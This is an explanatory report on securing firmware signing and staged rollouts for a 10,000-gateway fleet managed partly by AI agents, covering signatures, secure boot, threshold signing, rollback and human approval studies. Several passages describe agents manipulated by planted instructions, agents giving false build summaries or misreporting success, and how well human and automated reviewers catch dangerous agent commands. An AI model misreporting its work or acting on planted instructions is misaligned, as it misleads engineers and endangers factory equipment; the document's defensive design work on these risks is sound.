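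On 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) received what McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, calls its largest update since launch. Sage IT, a technology company, says the new version requires a protected server to check that each token was issued for it. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* dates that requirement to mid-2025. A server that makes the check will reject a token the coordinator received for a different server, but the check doesn't stop two agents from sharing a token for the same server. The MCP project's blog also describes a stable extension for managing access centrally within an organisation. Ganesan notes that the extension is based on the identity assertion grant.

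The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents and asked for comments on a possible demonstration project. Such projects produce non-binding example designs that companies can copy.

The gateway company doesn't have to wait for a common standard, because it controls the agents, the issuer and the fleet server. It would need one if, for example, a supplier's agent had to pass a request to the rollout agent. Until one exists, the company could treat the supplier's message as an ordinary bug report that carries no authority, and have its own coordinator start a new task.

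## Signing firmware: offline keys, several signers and checks on the device

The fleet server enforces the approval record, the token and the limits on delegation, so an attacker who takes over the server can ignore all three. Firmware signing adds a check that the gateway itself performs. If the fleet server and the agents can't reach the signing keys, control of the server isn't enough to install malicious firmware.

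### From source code to a running gateway

Version 4.2.1 would go through these steps:

1. An engineer reviews the source code and records the exact revision to build.
2. The build agent compiles that revision into an image.
3. A second computer, which the agents don't control, compiles the same revision and compares the hashes of the two images.
4. A program writes the manifest, the metadata that tells a gateway which image to install and under what conditions.
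5. Two of three designated engineers sign the manifest with keys they keep offline.
6. After an engineer approves the installation on ten gateways, the fleet server sends them the manifest and the image.
7. Each gateway checks both and writes the image to storage.
8. When the gateway restarts, its bootloader checks the image again before running it.

The signers decide whether 4.2.1 may run on the company's gateways at all. The approver decides which gateways should receive it now.

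*A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines a manifest format for small devices, usually called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). The manifest contains a sequence number, a list of the components to update and a series of simple commands, such as "compare the hardware type with this value" or "copy this data there". A signature on the manifest also protects the image, because the manifest contains the image's hash.

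A gateway verifies the manifest's signature, then checks that the manifest applies to its hardware. If both checks pass, it downloads the image, installs it and compares its hash with the manifest. If the build agent compiled 4.2.1 for another hardware revision, the gateway will reject it, provided the manifest names the revision correctly. Because the gateway makes these checks itself, the company can store images on a server it doesn't trust. Moran and colleagues note that an attacker who takes over such a server can at most block updates.

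SUIT is not yet a published standard. According to the IETF status page *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)*, draft 37 from June 2026 had reached the publication queue by September but was waiting for another document it refers to.

### Secure boot and rollback counters

The check at startup is called secure boot. *ASSURED* (Asokan, Nyman and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a chain in which each program verifies the signature on the next one before starting it. The chain begins with code that the manufacturer has made unchangeable. On a gateway, this code would check the bootloader, and the bootloader would check the firmware.

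Many small devices only compare a checksum at startup. This detects accidental damage, but an attacker can craft an image with the same checksum or replace the stored value. Secure boot needs a cryptographic hash, a signature, and a public key that the attacker can't replace.

Signatures alone don't prevent a rollback attack, in which someone installs an old version with a known flaw. The old image still has a valid signature. Medam and Bruce (2026), in *Automotive HSMs*, a study of security chips in cars, describe the usual defence, a counter in tamper-resistant memory that can only go up. Each image has a security number, and the device runs the image only if:

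security number of the image ≥ counter on the device

Suppose the counter is at 7 and version 4.2.1 has security number 8. Once 4.2.1 has proved stable, the gateway raises its counter to 8, and images with lower numbers no longer start. If the gateway raised the counter immediately, the company couldn't return to 4.2.0 if 4.2.1 turned out to be faulty. The company should therefore increase the security number only when older versions have a serious security flaw.

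SUIT's sequence number provides a related check. A gateway with several valid manifests must choose the latest one, but its policy may let it fall back to the previous one if the latest fails.

Secure boot verifies that the holders of the signing keys authorized an image, but not that the code is good. If they signed a faulty version 4.2.1, or an image with a backdoor they hadn't noticed, it would pass every signature check. The malicious TanStack packages similarly carried valid build evidence.

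Secure boot also checks only the firmware in the gateway's storage when it starts. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running firmware can take control without changing the stored image. The company's gateways also sit in other people's factories, where someone with physical access may be able to make the chip skip the check by disturbing its power supply.

Secure boot also doesn't show the company what a gateway is running. Asokan and colleagues describe a separate method, authenticated boot, which records a hash of each program as the device starts. Hardware can protect this record and sign it for the fleet server. That would guard against malicious firmware reporting a false hash, though many low-cost devices lack the hardware.

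### Dividing the keys between people and automation

If one key signed everything, the company would have to keep it online for routine work, where an agent or attacker might reach it. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software repositories, divides the work among four roles with separate keys. Uptane, its version for cars, adds a "director" that decides which device installs what. The gateway company could assign the keys like this:

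| Key | What it signs | Where the company keeps it | Can the agents' automation use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of public keys for the other TUF roles | Offline, with five people | No |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of released files | Offline, with three release signers | No |
| Snapshot | The current version of each metadata file | Online | Yes, through the release service |
| Timestamp | A regular statement of which snapshot is the latest | Online | Yes, through the release service |
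| Director | Instructions for individual gateways | Online, in the fleet server's signing hardware | Only with a valid approval record |
| Test | Images for the test bench | Online | Yes |

The company's policy allows the build agent to try its images with the test key, without waiting for the release signers. This key isn't part of TUF or Uptane, and gateways in service must reject images signed with it. Medam and Bruce describe chips that enforce this kind of separation by accepting different keys in development and in production.

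In this arrangement, the three release signers sign the SUIT manifest and the targets metadata in the same session. Someone who stole the snapshot and timestamp keys could hide a new release from the gateways but couldn't add their own image.

All TUF metadata has an expiry date. Suppose 4.2.1 fixes a security flaw, and an attacker who controls the repository keeps offering the old metadata for 4.2.0. Its signatures are still valid, so the gateways can only detect the problem from the expiry date. If timestamp statements expire after a day, the gateways will detect the outdated metadata by the next day. They should then raise an alarm and keep running, because stopping a factory's pumps would be worse than a late update. The gateways need a reliable clock for this check, and the signers have to renew the targets metadata before it expires even if there is no new release.

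If an attacker steals enough targets keys to sign a release, the holders of the root keys can sign a new list of trusted keys that omits the stolen ones. The bootloader also needs a way to receive this change, or it will continue to accept signatures made with the stolen keys.

Uptane divides this work between two repositories. The image repository contains the metadata for every released image, signed with the offline keys. The director repository receives a signed report of the software in each vehicle and returns instructions that identify each of the vehicle's small computers by serial number. A computer that performs the full check installs an image only if both repositories list that image.

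The gateway company's fleet server already works like a director. If the company added an image repository signed with offline keys, an attacker who controlled the fleet server could choose among released images but couldn't introduce a new one. The attacker could still send version 4.2.1 to all 10,000 gateways before anyone had tested it on ten, so offline signing doesn't replace the approval gate.

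Uptane allows weaker computers to check only the director's metadata. A gateway that did this would install anything the fleet server signed, so the company should require the full check on every gateway.

Asokan and colleagues criticise both TUF and Uptane for needing direct contact between manufacturer and device to set device-specific conditions, and for not verifying that the device has installed the update properly. The need for contact matters little to the gateway company because its server communicates with every gateway anyway. The lack of verification matters more, but the fleet server already checks each gateway after an installation.

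### Two signatures out of three

With threshold signing, a gateway accepts a release only if at least *m* of *n* designated keys have signed it. Suppose the company has three release signers and requires two signatures. If each key independently has a 5% chance of being in an attacker's hands during a given year, the attacker can sign a release with probability:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

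The first term covers the three ways to have exactly two keys, and the last covers having all three. The same calculation gives the chance that the company can sign when it needs to. If each signer is available with probability 0.9, it is:

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972

Other rules give different results:

| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker can sign | Chance that the company can sign |
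|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.116% | 99.1% |

Two of three is better than a single key in both respects. Three of five is better still, but the company has to train two more people and look after two more keys. The extra work seems worthwhile for the root keys, which the company rarely uses and which can replace all the others.

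The figures depend on the keys failing independently, and in practice they often share a weakness. Suppose all the signers use the same signing program, and there is a 2% chance that an attacker has altered it to swap the file just before signing. The total risk for two of three becomes:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 ≈ 0.027

That is almost four times the original figure. Requiring three of five signers would reduce it only to about 0.021, because the extra signers use the altered program too. The company would gain more by having the signers use different programs on different computers.

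A false summary from the build agent, such as "fixes a networking fault, all tests passed", can also mislead all three signers if they all rely on it. SUIT manifests have a section for such descriptions. The signature protects the description from later changes, but the gateway ignores it and acts on the commands and hashes. A signing program should therefore show the signers what the commands will do and present the description only as a comment.

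A bad release is more likely to be approved if the rollout agent can get two signatures from any of three signers than if it must get them from two fixed signers. Suppose each signer independently misses a particular fault with probability 0.3. Two fixed signers would both miss it with probability 0.09, but the probability that at least two of three would miss it is 0.216. If one signer refuses, the company should therefore stop the release until someone has resolved the objection, rather than ask the next signer.

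### Signing offline with a YubiKey

Torizon's *Hardening the software supply chain with a Yubikey* describes how to take signing keys offline in a real Uptane system that had kept them online. Torizon is an update service for small computers from the company Toradex, and the writer was a security intern there. In a hypothetical example, an attacker uses phishing or a leaked access key to take over the Torizon account of a customer with 10,000 devices. If the signing keys were still online, the attacker could send any software to every device.

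The intern's procedure has two parts. The setup replaces the keys:

1. Create new root and targets keys on a local computer, and have Torizon's tool replace the online keys with them. This deletes the online keys from the server.
2. Generate another key pair inside the YubiKey.
3. Add the YubiKey's public key to the list of keys that may sign targets metadata. Sign the new list with the root key and upload it.

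The signer then repeats a shorter sequence for each release:

1. Download the metadata, make the changes and increase its version number. The server rejects metadata with an unchanged number.
2. Export the metadata in its canonical form.
3. Enter the YubiKey's PIN and sign the exported file.
4. Attach the signature and upload the result.

The signing computer doesn't need an internet connection. Someone can carry the file to it and bring the signature back.

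The gateway company would have to tighten this procedure. The procedure keeps the root key in an ordinary file, but that key can authorize new signing keys, so it needs at least as much protection as the YubiKey. The setup also creates a targets key in a file and has no step to revoke it once the YubiKey's key is added. Anyone who copied that file could sign a release without the YubiKey.

The procedure uses the YubiKey's smart-card function, which requires a touch only if the owner turns that option on when creating the key. The commands in the account don't turn it on, so an agent that had the PIN and ran on the same computer could sign while the YubiKey was plugged in. The company should require a touch, keep agents off the signing computer, and require signatures from two people's tokens, though blind signing would remain a risk.

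### Why protecting the key isn't enough

Companies that release software every day often find offline signing too slow, so they keep the key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs on request without releasing the key. Their build systems call the HSM over the network.

Keeping the signing key in a hardware security module (HSM) prevents theft of the key but not misuse. If the build agent has a credential for the signing service, it can get images signed without holding the key. A planted instruction in the source code could lead the agent to compile a malicious image and submit its hash. The HSM would then return a signature that every gateway accepts, because a hash doesn't show whether the image is safe.

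A short-lived credential helps less with signing than with the fleet server. The agent's access to the signing service might end after 15 minutes, but a signature it obtained in that time would remain valid until the company withdrew the key or the metadata expired.

HSMs can limit how programs use a key. Those in Medam and Bruce's study accept only predefined commands and can restrict a key to one kind of operation. But a rule such as "this key may sign firmware" allows it to sign a bad image as well as a good one.

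The signing service needs its own approval check. It should take the whole image instead of a hash, compute the hash itself, and sign only if enough release signers have approved that hash. It should also record each request in a log that the build agent can't edit. Only the program that makes these checks should be able to call the HSM, because the agent can skip them if the build system can call the HSM directly.

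The same applies to the director key. If the fleet server both checks approval records and calls the HSM, someone who takes over the server can have the HSM sign any instruction. A separate signing service that verifies the engineer's approval would prevent that, but it would be another system to maintain.

### Rebuilding the image independently

The release signers can read source code, but they sign a compiled image, which nobody can usefully read. They need evidence that the image came from the source code they reviewed. Otherwise, the build agent could show them harmless code and give them an image built from different code.

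An independent rebuild can provide that evidence. A second computer compiles the same source code with the same tools and settings, and the signers compare the results:

SHA-256(build agent's image) = SHA-256(independent image)

This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always produce an identical file. Many builds aren't, because a compiler may insert the current time or the name of the folder it ran in, or combine files in whatever order the disk returns them. The company has to keep the time, folder name and file order constant, and record the exact version of every tool. It also has to compare the images before adding any signatures, because the signatures would differ.

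If the hashes don't match, the signers should refuse to sign until someone has explained the difference. The cause will often be harmless, such as a timestamp left in the build, but signers who are allowed to ignore harmless differences may ignore a malicious one too.

A match between the two builds is informative only to the extent that they are independent. If both computers download the same infected compiler, they can produce identical malicious images. They can also do so if the build agent prepares the second computer or chooses which revision it compiles. Each release signer could instead rebuild 4.2.1 on their own computer from the revision the engineer recorded, using tools from different sources where possible. This also reduces the risk from shared signing tools and summaries, since each signer gets the hash from their own build.

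A rebuild can't detect a fault in the source code, because both computers compile the same faulty code. Finding the fault still takes review and testing.

### Replacing the signature algorithm

Medam and Bruce expect cars to remain in service for 10 to 20 years, and industrial gateways may last as long. A signature algorithm that is secure when the company buys a gateway may not stay secure that long.

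On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a program's code won't remove them. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Post-quantum algorithms are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could eventually break the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures in common use.

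The statement doesn't name any algorithms, so the gateway company can't tell whether the weaknesses affect its own signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same change. It emphasized firmware signatures and the hardware that checks them, which "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for such systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January. The rule doesn't bind the gateway company, but the signature checks in its gateways may be just as hard to update.

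An attacker can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, so protecting them is urgent for a different reason. A forged signature is useful only while a device still accepts the signature algorithm, so collecting old signatures doesn't help an attacker if the company replaces the algorithm on its gateways before anyone breaks it.

Committing permanently to one post-quantum algorithm would still be risky. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system was at risk. Otto reports that later Anthropic research weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of NIST's standard signature algorithms. That result isn't a practical break either, and the joint statement describes it as unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses,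 but buying gateways that can check only ML-DSA for the next 20 years would be unwise.

NIST uses the term "crypto agility" for the ability to replace algorithms, including those in firmware and hardware, without losing security or interrupting operations. The gateway company could replace its signature algorithm like this:

1. Release an update, signed with the old algorithm, that adds the new public keys and the code to check the new signatures.
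2. Confirm that every gateway has installed it.
3. Sign each later release with both algorithms, and have the gateways require both signatures.
4. Stop accepting the old algorithm if it becomes unsafe.

Requiring both signatures protects the gateways as long as one of the algorithms remains secure. If the gateways accepted either one, an attacker who had broken the old algorithm could leave out the new signature. The company also has to finish the first two steps before anyone breaks the old algorithm. Otherwise, an attacker could forge an update that adds their own keys.

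The update has to change the bootloader as well as the firmware, or the check at startup will still use the old algorithm. On some gateways this won't be enough, because the unchangeable code that checks the bootloader supports only the old algorithm. An attacker who could forge signatures made with that algorithm could replace the bootloader and remove the new check. The company would have to replace those gateways and isolate them from untrusted networks until it does.

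New algorithms also need more space. A signature from Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve algorithm, takes 64 bytes, compared with 4,627 for the strongest version of ML-DSA. A gateway can easily store the larger signature in its main memory, but Medam and Bruce warn that security chips have little protected memory and were sized for older algorithms. For this reason, the NSA recommends buying equipment with spare memory and processing power.

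People disagree about how quickly to act. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out that the NSA's "immediate" steps would take months or years, and that some have to wait for others. The think tank advises organisations to begin immediately but not to rush new algorithms onto equipment that can't handle them, which would cause outages. The gateway company would therefore first need to find out which algorithms each model's startup code can check. The agents could compile this list from hardware records, but engineers would have to install the new bootloaders because the company's policy doesn't let agents replace them.

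The signing tokens will need replacing too, because the YubiKey in Torizon's account signs with RSA or Ed25519, and a large quantum computer could break either. But the company can replace three signers' tokens in a day, so it should prioritize the gateways and make sure that any new gateways it buys can accept a new algorithm.

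## Releasing firmware to a fleet: stages, rollback and emergencies

Once the release signers have signed version 4.2.1, the company has to install it on 10,000 gateways. In *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (IETF RFC 9019), Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2021) expect connected devices to update without user involvement. Many of these devices have no screen or keyboard, and a large fleet would stay vulnerable for too long if somebody had to attend to each device. An approval gate seems to conflict with this, because it holds an update until a human agrees.

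The conflict disappears if people approve the release instead of each installation. Gateways with the same hardware revision all receive the same image, so an engineer would learn almost nothing from the 500th confirmation that they hadn't learned from the first. At one minute each, 10,000 confirmations would take 167 hours.

RFC 9019 also puts a human decision at this point. The firmware author can't start an update and instead passes the image to the device operator, who runs the fleet and triggers the installation. In critical infrastructure, a device can refuse any update that lacks signatures from both the author and the operator.

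Someone on site may still need to decide when to install the update. Installing 4.2.1 restarts the gateway, and a factory may need its pump connected at that moment. Moran and colleagues accept that a device's user must sometimes confirm an update for safety reasons. The gateway could download 4.2.1 and wait for the factory's operator to choose a time, though the operator would have no control over which image it installs.

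### Stages for version 4.2.1

The company could release 4.2.1 like this:

| Stage | Gateways in service running 4.2.1 afterwards | Who starts it | Minimum wait before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test bench | 0 | Rollout agent | One day |
| Pilot | 10 | One engineer | One day |
| First group | 310 | Two engineers | Three days |
| Second group | 2,000 | Two engineers | Three days |
| Remaining gateways | 10,000 | Two engineers | None |

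The whole release takes seven human approvals and at least eight days. Each stage has its own approval record, so the engineers who approve the first group haven't agreed to the second.

Within an approved stage, the rollout agent can schedule installations around factory working hours, monitor the results and pause the rollout. It doesn't need approval to pause, because a pause leaves the remaining gateways unchanged. However, a manipulated agent could delay a security fix by pausing repeatedly, so every pause should alert an engineer. A person must approve starting the pilot, moving to a larger group and continuing after a failed check.

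The fleet server should run the checks itself, since agents sometimes misreport success. For example, it might require 99% of updated gateways to reconnect within 15 minutes, which means all ten in the pilot. If only nine reconnect, the server stops the rollout, and the agent can't lower the threshold. The agent may suggest that the missing gateway lost power, and it may be right. But an engineer should phone the factory before signing an override, which should name the failed check and give the reason for continuing.

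### What a test group can detect

Suppose a fault affects a share p of all gateways, and the company tests the new version on n gateways chosen at random. The probability that at least one of them fails is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of gateways affected | 10 tested | 100 tested | 300 tested | 1,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.95 | Over 0.99 |
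| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

The pilot of ten is therefore useful only for detecting faults that affect a large part of the fleet. To have a 0.95 probability of detecting a fault that affects a fraction p of gateways, the company needs to test about 3/p gateways, which is 300 for a 1% fault and 3,000 for a 0.1% fault. A 1% fault would still escape a test on 300 gateways about one time in 20, and would then disable about 97 of the others.

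The formula also assumes that engineers recognise a failure when it happens. If 1% of gateways are offline on an ordinary day, three offline gateways out of 300 don't show that anything is wrong with 4.2.1. The company can compare the group with 300 similar gateways that still run 4.2.0.

Some faults escape testing however large the test group is. If the company tests only on the gateways nearest its office, and they all have the same hardware revision, it learns nothing about other revisions. It should pick gateways from every revision and every type of network connection. A memory fault that crashes the device after 30 days won't show up during a three-day wait. Other faults appear only at scale, such as when 8,000 gateways reconnect at once and overload the fleet server. A gateway can also report that it is healthy while sending the wrong pressure to a pump, and an attacker can write firmware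 that behaves normally until a chosen date.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

A fault can also lie dormant until a later update triggers it. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers (The Hacker News, 2024). The update contained detection rules, not firmware, for Falcon, a security program that runs partly in the core of Windows and loads early in startup. A fault in Falcon can stop a computer before it can download a repair, which is also the main danger with firmware.

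CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule from February 2024. The rule type defined 21 input fields, but Falcon supplied only 20. The early rules accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never read it and the mismatch caused no trouble. When one of the July rules required a particular value there, Falcon read past the end of the input list in memory and crashed Windows.

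CrowdStrike's validation program had passed the new rule because the program was also written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 inputs. An approver who read the rule would probably have passed it too, since the error was in other code. A signature check couldn't have caught the error either, because the update did come from CrowdStrike.

CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) lists the faulty file's timestamp as 04:09 UTC and the corrected file's as 05:27. CrowdStrike therefore withdrew the update within about 78 minutes, but some computers kept crashing and couldn't stay online long enough to receive the fix. About 99% of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage. The gateway company couldn't rely on reacting quickly either, because its server could update the whole fleet within minutes.

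CrowdStrike did not release the July rules in stages. Falcon crashed the next time Windows sent it a certain kind of notification, so even a small test group would almost certainly have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike now releases new rules to a test group first, then to larger and larger groups, and waits after each release to collect data. Customers can also choose when and where to install them.

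CrowdStrike classifies these rules as configuration data, not code. The gateway company should therefore stage changes to settings as well as firmware, because a wrong network setting could disconnect the whole fleet as quickly as a bad firmware update.

### Returning to the old image

Staging limits how many gateways receive a faulty image, and a second storage partition can rescue many of those that do. With two partitions, an update works like this:

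1. The gateway runs 4.2.0 from the first partition and writes 4.2.1 to the second. If the power fails during the write, 4.2.0 is still intact.
2. The gateway checks the new image's signature and hash, sets a flag that means "try this image once", and restarts.
3. The bootloader clears the flag, starts a watchdog timer and runs 4.2.1. The watchdog restarts the gateway unless the firmware keeps resetting it.
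4. The new firmware tests whether it can reach the network and the connected machines. If it can, it marks itself as good.
5. If it crashes, freezes or fails the test, the gateway restarts. The bootloader finds no flag and no mark, so it runs 4.2.0.

If this works on nine out of ten failing gateways, a fault that affects 1% of the fleet leads to 10 site visits instead of 100. A gateway without room for two full images can keep a small recovery image that only installs firmware.

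If the test in step four only requires 4.2.1 to start, a gateway that has lost its network connection will still mark the new version as good, and someone will have to visit it. But if the test requires 4.2.1 to reach the fleet server, a server outage will make healthy gateways go back to 4.2.0. The second problem is less serious, and the company can mostly avoid it by not starting installations during an outage.

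Returning to the old image doesn't reverse everything the update changed. If 4.2.1 converts the gateway's settings to a new format, 4.2.0 may not be able to read them, so the gateway should keep a copy of the old settings.

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, drafted in 2017 and finalised in May 2018, divide the subject into protection, detection and recovery. Protection mostly means the signature checks. Detection must still work after a successful attack on the firmware and must be able to start a recovery that restores an authentic version. On the gateways, the code for detection and recovery therefore has to be somewhere firmware 4.2.1 can't change it.

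The draft allows watchdog timers alongside integrity checks to catch startup problems other than corruption. It also recommends keeping a copy of an attacked image where practical, since recovery may destroy the evidence. A log can record who authorized each update or recovery, and when.

### Rollback as a safeguard and as an attack

The ability to return to 4.2.0 can also help an attacker if that version has a security flaw. MITRE's *TID-216*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, describes how a group called BlackTech exploited old flaws after downgrading firmware.

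The rollback counter blocks this attack, but raising it too early would also stop the company from returning to 4.2.0. MITRE describes a solution called "update on command", in which the device raises the counter only after the management service sends a secure message that the new version has no known faults.

The company could send this message a month after the last stage, or sooner if attackers are exploiting a flaw in 4.2.0. Two engineers should approve the message because nobody can lower the counter once it has been raised. An agent that could send it alone could prevent the fleet from rolling back to 4.2.0 while 4.2.1 was still being tested.

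Before then, the engineers can include permission to return to 4.2.0 in each stage's approval record. The rollout agent could then reverse a failed stage overnight without waking anyone. If 4.2.1 fixes a serious security flaw, they should leave that permission out, because a manipulated agent could use it to bring the flaw back.

After raising the counter, the company can still release the old code under a new version number. Doing so requires the release signers, brings back any flaws in the old code, and helps only gateways that can still receive an update.

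### When waiting is dangerous

An eight-day rollout is reasonable for a networking fault but may be too slow for a flaw that attackers already know about. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) warns that attackers can use AI to find flaws and develop exploits within hours. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident response firm Mandiant, puts the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, which means attacks routinely begin before a patch exists. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher doesn't consider the 2025 breaches a direct result of AI.

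Faster approval shortens the exposure after a patch exists, though it can't prevent earlier attacks. Suppose attackers take over 0.5% of unpatched gateways each day. During the eight-day plan, they would take over about 314 of the 8,000 gateways in the last stage. If the company instead skips the stages, and the new version has a 5% chance of disabling 20% of the fleet, the expected loss is 100 gateways. Skipping the stages would then be better than waiting eight days.

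A compressed rollout is better than either. If the company completes all the stages in one day, attackers take over about 40 of those 8,000 gateways. A pilot of ten gateways would have a 0.89 probability of revealing a fault that affects 20% of the fleet, provided the fault appears at once. This cuts the expected loss from 100 gateways to about 11. If attacks were ten times rarer, attackers would take over only about 32 gateways during the eight-day plan, and there would be less reason to hurry. The company won't know these rates precisely, but the calculation suggests shortening the waits in an emergency rather than abandoning the stages.

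Few flaws justify even that. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and defer the rest. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* reports a three-day deadline for flaws that meet three of four criteria: the system faces the internet, attackers already exploit the flaw, they can automate the attack, and it gives them substantial control. At one agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell under that deadline, and more than 60% could wait for the next regular update. The order gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December, to adopt the rules. It doesn't bind the gateway company, but the criteria would help the company decide what counts as an emergency.

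The order also requires agencies to check some systems for intruders before patching, because a patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. The rollout agent could save each gateway's logs and a copy of its running image before installing 4.2.1.

### Three ways to approve an emergency update

| Arrangement | Likely delay | When people decide | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
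| Pre-approved class of changes | Minutes | Before the emergency | The class covers a change nobody had in mind |
| On-call approvers | Up to an hour | During the emergency | Nobody answers, or someone approves while half asleep |
| Emergency access with later review | Minutes, once an engineer is available | One engineer during it, others afterwards | The damage precedes the review |

Pre-approval works best for small changes that the company can undo. ASD's ACSC recommends "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible" automated responses to security incidents. For example, the engineers could let an agent close one vulnerable network port on the gateways for up to 24 hours, if tests have shown that the machines don't need the port. Closing the port reduces the danger while people examine the patch.

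The same guidance supports automatic patching of internet-facing services if a bad patch is unlikely or easy to reverse. Under it, boards should also accept more short outages from rushed patches. A website can usually be offline for a few minutes, but a factory may not be able to tolerate a gateway restarting at the wrong time. The company might pre-approve the ten-gateway pilot for releases the signers have marked urgent, but not the later stages. The urgent mark must come from the signers, because a fake security warning could lead an agent to label any image a critical fix.

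For the larger stages, the company needs people on call. If each engineer has an 80% chance of answering within 30 minutes, the chance that two engineers both answer is 64%. With four on call, the chance that at least two answer is 97%. The engineers should get the same full request as on any other day, along with the evidence that attackers are using the flaw.

Emergency access is for when the gate itself has failed, for instance because the credential service is down during an attack. An engineer takes a sealed hardware token from a safe and uses it to start an update without the usual approval. The token should trigger an alarm and work for only an hour, and no agent should be able to use it. The gateways still check the release signatures, so the engineer can install only released images. The next day, someone who wasn't involved compares the log with what the gateways installed. If the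 company uses emergency access every month, its ordinary procedure is too slow and needs changing.

### Human decisions and failsafes in factories

The gateways connect to pumps and machines, so they are part of operational technology (OT), the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published voluntary guidance on AI in OT with seven other government bodies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it.

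The rollout agent can therefore propose a time for a restart, but it shouldn't decide whether a pump can safely lose its gateway for two minutes. The factory's operator should make that decision, or it should follow fixed rules that the factory's engineers wrote. The agencies suggest putting an AI system's recommendations through the existing change-approval process, so the factory wouldn't need a separate procedure for the agent.

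The guidance also calls for failsafes that return an AI-supported process to manual work or conventional automation. At the gateway company, the stages, checks and automatic rollback to 4.2.0 should work without a language model. If the agents fail halfway through a release, the fleet server should finish the installations in progress and wait for an engineer.

Another recommendation is to avoid giving AI systems lasting inbound access to OT networks. RFC 9019 allows devices to check a server for updates rather than wait for the server to contact them, so factories could block all incoming connections. But a gateway that checks once a day may receive an emergency fix a day late. Checking every 15 minutes would add little load to a wired connection.

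The agencies also warn that people who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails. The company could have its engineers carry out one small release a year without the agents, including a deliberate return to the previous version.

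## How much to automate: the cost and reliability of human confirmation

Releasing version 4.2.1 takes seven human approvals, which add little safety if the engineers would approve a bad image as readily as a good one. Most of the evidence on how well people review agents' requests comes from coding agents, whose users may get dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day.

### Approval rates and error rates

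Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%. On their own, such figures are weak evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests, though people often cite them as such. Most requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

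Two reviewers with the same approval rate can miss very different numbers of harmful requests. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful and each reviewer refuses 300, for an approval rate of 97%. One reviewer could refuse all 10 harmful requests while the other refuses only one and approves the other nine.

To measure the error rate, researchers need requests they already know to be harmful. Anthropic had a research vendor run such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

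The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a careless approval had no consequences for them. Anthropic makes the automated reviewer that outperformed them. Engineers responsible for 10,000 gateways would probably do better than the testers, but the study can't show by how much.

Fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so even fresh testers let through roughly five out of six. Asking less often might prevent the decline, but it wouldn't make these testers good reviewers.

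People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. One group of 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions in a simulated day, and they blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. Their prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. These descriptions may have helped, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The participants also refused about 6% of the actions that their task required.

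### What approvers report about their habits

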